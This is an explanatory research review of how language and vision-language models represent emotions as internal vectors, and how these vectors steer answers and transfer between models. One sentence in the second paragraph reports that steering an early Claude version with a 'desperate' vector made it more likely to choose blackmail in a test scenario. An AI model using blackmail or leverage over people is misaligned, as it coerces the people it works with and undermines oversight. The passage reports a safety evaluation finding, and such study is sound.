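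Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training, and found correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. To test whether word embeddings could explain these results, Hollowell averaged the fixed vectors that Gemma looks up for each token before its first layer. The correlation with valence was still 0.48, but the correlation with arousal was only 0.18. Some of the geometry of story vectors therefore comes directly from the words in the stories, and the network computes the rest.

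The vectors also affect what Claude does. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and used these choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that adding the "desperate" vector made an early version of the model more likely to choose blackmail in a test scenario. It also cautions that these results do not show whether the model feels anything.

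### Seven sources of emotional material

Xing and colleagues applied the same method to pictures as well as text, using Ekman's six emotions. Their text came from three sets of stories, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL, with 1,200 stories per emotion. The emotion word appeared in fewer than 1% of the stories in each Qwen set.

They took photographs of real faces from AffectNet and RAF-DB, and used an image generator to make portraits and scenes meant to evoke an emotion. Each of these four sources supplied 3,000 pictures per emotion, except RAF-DB, which supplied at most 500. For each picture, they averaged the residual stream over all the image tokens.

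The three models were Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B, all of which have a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. InternVL3.5's language model is based on Qwen3, so comparisons with Ministral-3 are a better test of whether different models share emotion directions.

### Different directions, similar arrangement

Within each model, the researchers compared each emotion's vector from stories with its vector from pictures. The average cosine similarity over the six emotions was between 0.15 and 0.31 for every combination of sources. This is low but not negligible, because two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

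Cosine similarity compares emotions one at a time, so it can be low even when the two sets of vectors are arranged similarly. In this invented two-dimensional example, the image vectors are the story vectors rotated by 74 degrees.

| Emotion (invented) | Story vector | Image vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | (1, 0) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 |
| Fear | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.35, 0.94) | 0.28 |
| Happiness | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.28 |

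The cosine between each emotion's story vector and its image vector is only 0.28. But the emotions have the same arrangement in both sets, with a cosine of 0.8 between anger and fear and −0.6 between anger and happiness. A researcher could use anger and fear to work out the rotation from story vectors to image vectors, then apply it to the story vector for happiness and get exactly the image vector.

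Xing and colleagues ran this kind of test on the real vectors. They fitted a rotation (possibly with a reflection) to five emotions and applied it to the sixth, leaving out each emotion in turn. For AffectNet and the two generated sources, the average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors for the left-out emotion was 0.29 to 0.53. A cosine of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, so the predictions are better than chance but far from exact.

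A good fit to the five emotions would have been weak evidence by itself, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable angles and five pairs of vectors determine very few of them. When the researchers fitted a rotation to all six pairs, the cosines rose to between 0.89 and 0.98, but replacing the image vectors with random directions still gave 0.86. The random directions scored about zero on an emotion left out of the fit.

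The left-out emotion isn't completely unseen, however, because each vector is a difference from the average over all six emotions. Before scaling, the six vectors add up to zero, so the sixth is minus the sum of the other five. Xing and colleagues removed much of this information by centring the five vectors again before fitting. They also repeated the whole procedure 500 times with the emotion labels in one set shuffled. Shuffled vectors still add up to zero, so this control benefits from the same constraint as the real test. All 27 comparisons with AffectNet and the generated sources scored more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average, but only four of the nine with RAF-DB did.

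These cosines could be low even if the arrangements were identical. The five emotions leave most of the rotation undetermined, so the researchers choose the rotation that changes the remaining directions as little as possible. If all six emotions were equally different from one another, the differences among five of them would not help predict the sixth's direction. Comparing the cosines with those from shuffled labels is therefore more informative than measuring how far they fall below 1.

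### Steering with vectors from stories

Story vectors and image vectors can be arranged similarly even if a model can't use them in the same way. To test whether it can, Xing and colleagues added vectors at the image tokens while the model processed a face and completed the phrase "They feel", mostly using faces the model had already classified correctly. The table shows the change in log-probability for the added emotion and, after the slash, the average change for the other five emotions. The faces are from AffectNet, and the story vectors come from the stories by Qwen3-VL.

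| Model | Image vectors | Story vectors | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | +4.96 / −1.43 | +4.77 / −1.09 | +0.19 / +0.24 |
| InternVL3.5 | +2.19 / −0.52 | +1.88 / −0.36 | +0.11 / +0.11 |
| Ministral-3 | +1.29 / −0.19 | +1.20 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.02 |

An increase of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140, enough to raise it from 0.1% to 14%. Story vectors worked nearly as well as image vectors in all three models, without any rotation. On RAF-DB faces, they worked slightly better.

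A pure rotation can't explain this result. In the invented example, the story vector for anger has a cosine of 0.28 with the image vector for anger but 0.6 with the image vector for happiness, so adding it would push the model mainly toward happiness. The real story vectors, however, raised the right emotion. The two vectors for an emotion probably share a component that later layers use, while the rest of each vector reflects differences between stories and pictures. If two unit vectors each had a component of 0.5 along a shared direction and were otherwise unrelated, their cosine would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is within the measured range.

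Steering was fairly specific to emotion. Adding image vectors to Qwen3-VL changed its answer about the emotion on 47% of RAF-DB images on average, but changed its answer about the person's gender on only 2%, so the model can evidently still process the face. Gender is an easy test, though, because the question has two answers and the model is usually confident. A harder test would be to check whether steering also changes answers about a feature closer to expression, such as whether the mouth is open.

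The effect also varied by emotion, which the averages don't show. The anger vector changed 79% of the answers about emotion, while the disgust vector changed only 13%. In a larger test on AffectNet, adding the disgust vector made the model answer "disgusted" on fewer than 1% of images. The vectors for the other five emotions produced their matching answers on 14% to 60% of images.

The vectors might still work by making an emotion word more likely, whatever the face looks like. Some results fit this explanation. Adding the vectors just before the answer, instead of at the image tokens, raised the emotion almost as much (4.73 versus 4.96). Adding them at the image tokens also changed the model's answers about how an absent person felt, about two thirds as much as it changed the answers about the person in the picture.

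The vectors also changed Qwen3-VL's answers to a question that didn't mention emotion. When Xing and colleagues asked the model to choose between "safe" and "dangerous", the anger and fear vectors pushed it toward "dangerous" and the happiness vector pushed it toward "safe". The vectors therefore encode some of an emotion's implications as well as its name, though the effects of disgust and sadness differed between the two face datasets.

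To test whether Qwen3-VL normally relies on these directions, the researchers removed the whole space spanned by its six vectors from the image tokens. Accuracy on AffectNet faces fell from 98.6% to 78.1%, while removing a random space of the same size had no effect. The model evidently uses these directions to recognise emotions, but it keeps most of its accuracy when they are removed at that layer. The layer wasn't chosen to maximise the steering effect, which was largest at earlier layers in all three models.

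### The choice of stimuli matters more than the choice of model

Xing and colleagues compared how different sets of vectors arrange the emotions by ranking the 15 distances between pairs of emotions in each set and correlating the rankings. The median correlation was 0.95 when two models processed the same material and 0.66 when one model processed material from two different sources. A second measure of arrangement gave medians of 0.99 and 0.90, respectively.

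RAF-DB caused much of the difference. Within a model, the median correlation between RAF-DB's ranking and those of the other sources was 0.04. AffectNet puts disgust near anger and fear near surprise, matching the emotions people tend to confuse, while RAF-DB puts disgust near happiness and fear near anger. The pattern was the same in all three models.

Of the 50 AffectNet pictures closest to Qwen3-VL's AffectNet disgust vector, 80% were labeled "disgust". Of the 50 RAF-DB pictures closest to its RAF-DB disgust vector, only 8% were, while 46% were labeled happy and 44% neutral. The rarity of disgusted faces in RAF-DB's test set probably doesn't explain this result alone, because angry faces are about equally rare and made up 72% of the 50 pictures closest to the anger vector.

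The RAF-DB disgust vector still helps distinguish disgust from the other emotions. When the researchers subtracted the average over emotions from each picture and chose the best-matching of the six vectors, they correctly identified 60% of the disgusted faces. A vector made by subtracting an average describes how one emotion differs from the other five, and it can do this well even if it doesn't pick out good examples from a mixed collection. The two datasets may also contain different kinds of disgust, but the study doesn't identify which visual features are responsible.

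The comparison between sources and models is somewhat uneven because when two models process the same pictures, any quirks of those pictures make their vectors more alike. A fairer test would split each source in half and give each model a different half. The three models are also similar in size, and two have related language models, so a more varied group might differ more.

The method used to extract emotion vectors can affect the results as much as the material they are extracted from. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted vectors for 20 emotions from text that the models generated, then changed eight details of the procedure, including the prompts, the layer and the baseline. For the same model, the arrangements of the vectors from the two procedures had a correlation of 0.02 to 0.03. When two studies find different emotion geometries, the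 cause may therefore be the extraction method rather than the models.

### What valence and arousal capture

In Xing and colleagues' vectors, the first axis usually matched human ratings of valence, with a median correlation of 0.90 across the 21 combinations of model and source. Arousal was much less consistent, with average correlations from 0.22 for generated portraits to 0.89 for RAF-DB. With only six emotions, chance alone would produce an average absolute correlation of about 0.38, and three of the seven sources scored below that for arousal.

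The number of emotions is part of the problem. When Hollowell recalculated the axes using random groups of 27 emotions instead of all 171, arousal moved off the second axis in two thirds of the groups. The stories used to extract the vectors also matter. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extracted vectors from two open-weight models, Gemma and Apertus, using stories written by each. In both models, Gemma's stories gave correlations with arousal more than twice as high as Apertus's stories did, so the stories must differ in something that affects the vectors in both models. Gemma's may vary more in intensity.

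RAF-DB had the best match with arousal but the most unusual relationships between emotions, so a high correlation with arousal doesn't mean that the rest of the arrangement is typical.

Even when both axes are clear, they account for only about 40% of the variance among the 171 vectors in Claude and in Gemma, and for 55% to 75% among six emotions. They barely separate anger from fear, for example, so the two must also differ in some other way, such as who is to blame or whether the danger is still to come. The steering results depend on these other differences, because a vector for general unpleasantness could not reliably make a model answer "angry" instead of "afraid".

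### Carrying vectors from one model to another

Emotion vectors from Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL have a cosine similarity of about zero. This is expected, because nothing in separate training makes two networks use the same coordinates. To compare the vectors, researchers need a way to convert one network's coordinates into the other's.

Xing and colleagues learned the conversion without using any emotion vectors. They ran both models on the same 3,000 photographs from ImageNet and looked for the rotation $R$ that made the activations match best:

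$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert X_{\text{source}}\,R - X_{\text{target}} \rVert$$

Corresponding rows of $X_{\text{source}}$ and $X_{\text{target}}$ contain the two models' activations for the same photograph, with each model's average subtracted. The researchers then applied $R$ to Ministral-3's emotion vectors and added the results to Qwen3-VL while it processed AffectNet faces. For comparison, they learned a second map from 3,000 neutral faces.

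| Vectors added to Qwen3-VL | Cosine with Qwen3-VL's vectors from the same source | Added emotion | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, from images | 1.00 | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| Ministral-3, images, no map | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ministral-3, images, random rotation | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Ministral-3, images, neutral-face map | 0.70 | +4.11 | −0.77 |
| Ministral-3, images, ImageNet map | 0.47 | +3.33 | −0.45 |
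| Ministral-3, stories, ImageNet map | 0.29 | +3.01 | −0.47 |

Without a map, Ministral-3's vectors had no useful effect. With the ImageNet map, they had about two thirds of the effect of Qwen3-VL's own vectors. The last row is the most striking because vectors from stories in one model changed how another interpreted faces, using a map learned only from photographs.

A rotation fitted to emotion vectors can match them merely because it has so many adjustable parameters. This result addresses that concern best because the researchers fixed the rotation before applying it to any emotion. The cosine also rose from 0.14 with 100 ImageNet photographs to 0.47 with 3,000.

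ImageNet does contain some emotion, however, because many of its photographs include people, some of whom are smiling. Learning the map only from pictures of tools and buildings would be a stricter test.

Vectors can transfer between models without a map if the models already share coordinates. InternVL3.5's image vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with Qwen3-VL's and steered Qwen3-VL almost as well as its own vectors did. Applying the ImageNet map reduced their steering effect from 4.83 to 3.89.

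### A shared emotion subspace

If the models share parts of each emotion, averaging their vectors should keep the common part and cancel much of the rest. Xing and colleagues rotated all three models into one set of coordinates, again using only pictures without emotion labels. For each emotion, they then averaged the 21 vectors, from seven sources in each of three models, into a "consensus vector". The shared subspace contains every direction that can be made by combining the differences among the six consensus vectors.

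This subspace has at most five dimensions because the six differences add up to zero. Six random directions that add up to zero would also span five dimensions, so this limit isn't a finding about emotion. With 171 emotions, the same method could give up to 170 dimensions. The number of dimensions matters less than whether this subspace contains the parts that affect the models' answers.

The researchers therefore split each of Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors into a part inside the subspace and a remainder outside it, and scaled both to the same length before adding each one. The part inside raised the matching emotion by 5.39, slightly more than the original vector's 4.96, while the remainder raised it by only 1.00. Random directions outside the subspace raised it by 0.19, so the remainder still contains some information about emotion. Without the scaling, the part inside raised the emotion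 by 5.14 and the remainder by 0.68.

Averaged over all sources, the cosine between a vector and its projection onto the subspace was about 0.6 in each model, so the subspace contains only about 36% of a typical vector's squared length. If two vectors shared exactly this part and nothing else, their cosine would be about 0.36, not far above the 0.15 to 0.31 measured between stories and pictures. This supports the idea that each vector combines a common component with one specific to its source.

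The test on Qwen3-VL is partly circular because its vectors helped to define the subspace. Xing and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the consensus vectors on two versions of Gemma-3, which they had not used to derive those vectors. Both versions have residual streams of a different width, so the researchers used paired pictures to learn a new map to each one. They also steered at a fifth of the usual strength.

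| Vectors added | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | +3.66 / −0.02 | +4.04 / −0.06 |
| Consensus, neutral-face map | +3.59 / +0.18 | +3.47 / +0.08 |
| Consensus, ImageNet map | +3.35 / +0.11 | +3.16 / 0.00 |
| Random directions | −0.03 / +0.28 | +0.39 / +0.35 |

The consensus vectors had 78% to 98% of the effect of Gemma's own vectors on the added emotion. They also worked better than vectors from any one of the three original models, even though some of those had a higher cosine similarity to Gemma's own vectors. Averaging seems to remove components that raise a vector's cosine similarity but don't help it steer the model. At this strength, neither Gemma's own vectors nor the consensus vectors lowered the other emotions much.

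### Could the models have learned the same thing from the same data?

None of these controls shows why the models agree. Models from different companies may have learned from many of the same web pages, and that overlap could make all of these tests succeed.

Jeong found a similar pattern in text-only models. Five families of small language models arranged 21 emotions in much the same way, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Jeong gives three possible explanations. Learning to predict text may lead to this arrangement whatever the architecture, the models' training data may overlap, or the arrangement may be a property of how people write about emotion. Jeong concludes that the results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

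Assistant training is a less likely cause. Hollowell studied a model without assistant training and found much the same geometry as in Claude. In each of Jeong's five model families, the versions with and without this training had correlations of at least 0.92.

Using seven sources doesn't solve the problem either. It shows that the common part doesn't depend on one set of stories or pictures, but it changes only the test inputs, not the training data. Some of the sources also come from related systems, since Qwen models wrote two of the three sets of stories and generated both kinds of artificial picture. The real faces didn't come from Qwen models, but people labeled them with the same emotion categories that appear throughout the models' training data.

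Researchers could separate these explanations by training two small vision-language models on text and captions with no documents in common, then repeating the transfer. If Ministral-style vectors from one model still steered the other after mapping, shared documents could not be the reason. Training each model in a different language would be a stronger test, because the models would also have learned from different ways of describing emotion.
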